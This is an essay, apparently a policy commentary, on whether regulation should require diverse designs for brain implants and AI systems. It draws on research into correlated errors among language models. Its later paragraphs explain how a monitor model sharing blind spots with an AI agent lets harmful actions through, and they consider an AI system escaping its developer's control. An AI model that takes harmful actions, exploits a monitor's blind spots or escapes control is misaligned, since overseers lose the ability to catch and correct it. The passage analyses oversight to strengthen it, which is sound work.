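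Requiring diverse designs for brain implants would therefore be premature. A few hundred people have implants, and they use several kinds of device, so they cannot suffer an epidemic on the scale Karchevskyi and colleagues fear. They need well-funded makers more than they need additional ones. The case for a diversity rule would be much stronger if millions of people used one model.

Karchevskyi and colleagues also hope that diversity will limit the power of global corporations. It may do so before the operation, when a patient can choose among suppliers, but afterwards she depends on one. Common standards for connectors and batteries would make it easier to change supplier, but different implants would then share more parts.

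### Diversity among AI systems

Karchevskyi and colleagues conclude that technology in general should also be "as diverse as possible". For AI, this could mean requiring hospitals or ministries to use models from several companies, or to have one company's model check another's.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how often large language models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models on one public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. A comparison of 349 models on harder questions found 42 per cent agreement, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different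 companies.

Part of that last result may come from mistakes in the test. Researchers who rechecked the questions behind the first comparison estimated that about 6.5 per cent contain mistakes. If two good models both gave the right answer to a wrongly marked question, they would appear to share an error. Such mistakes cannot explain the whole result, because Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when 20 models rated job applicants and people supplied the correct ratings.

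Kim and colleagues also used the ratings to simulate 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every employer had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, but any whom the models wrongly marked down would have gained little from applying to 20 employers.

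Using one model to check another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. Suppose an AI agent takes a harmful action in 1 per cent of cases. If a monitor missed a tenth of these actions, harm would get through in 0.1 per cent of all cases. If shared blind spots made it miss half, the figure would be 0.5 per cent, five times higher but still better than with no monitor. A legislature that required such checks should ask for evidence of how often the two systems fail together, since coming from different companies is little evidence that they fail independently.

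Diversity is more dangerous where a single failure could cause a catastrophe. Two backups are safer than one because both have to fail, but each additional developer of a very powerful system is one more that might lose control of it. Several developers might also take less care than one if they raced each other.

Karchevskyi and colleagues could reply that a single developer would hold far too much power, and that other developers' systems could help contain one that escaped. The first point is a strong argument for public control over who builds such systems, but it does not lower the risk that one of several will fail. Containment works only if the other systems are capable enough, remain under control themselves and can act in time. A law could encourage many designs for monitors, backups and ordinary products while limiting how many companies may build systems for which a single failure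 could be catastrophic.
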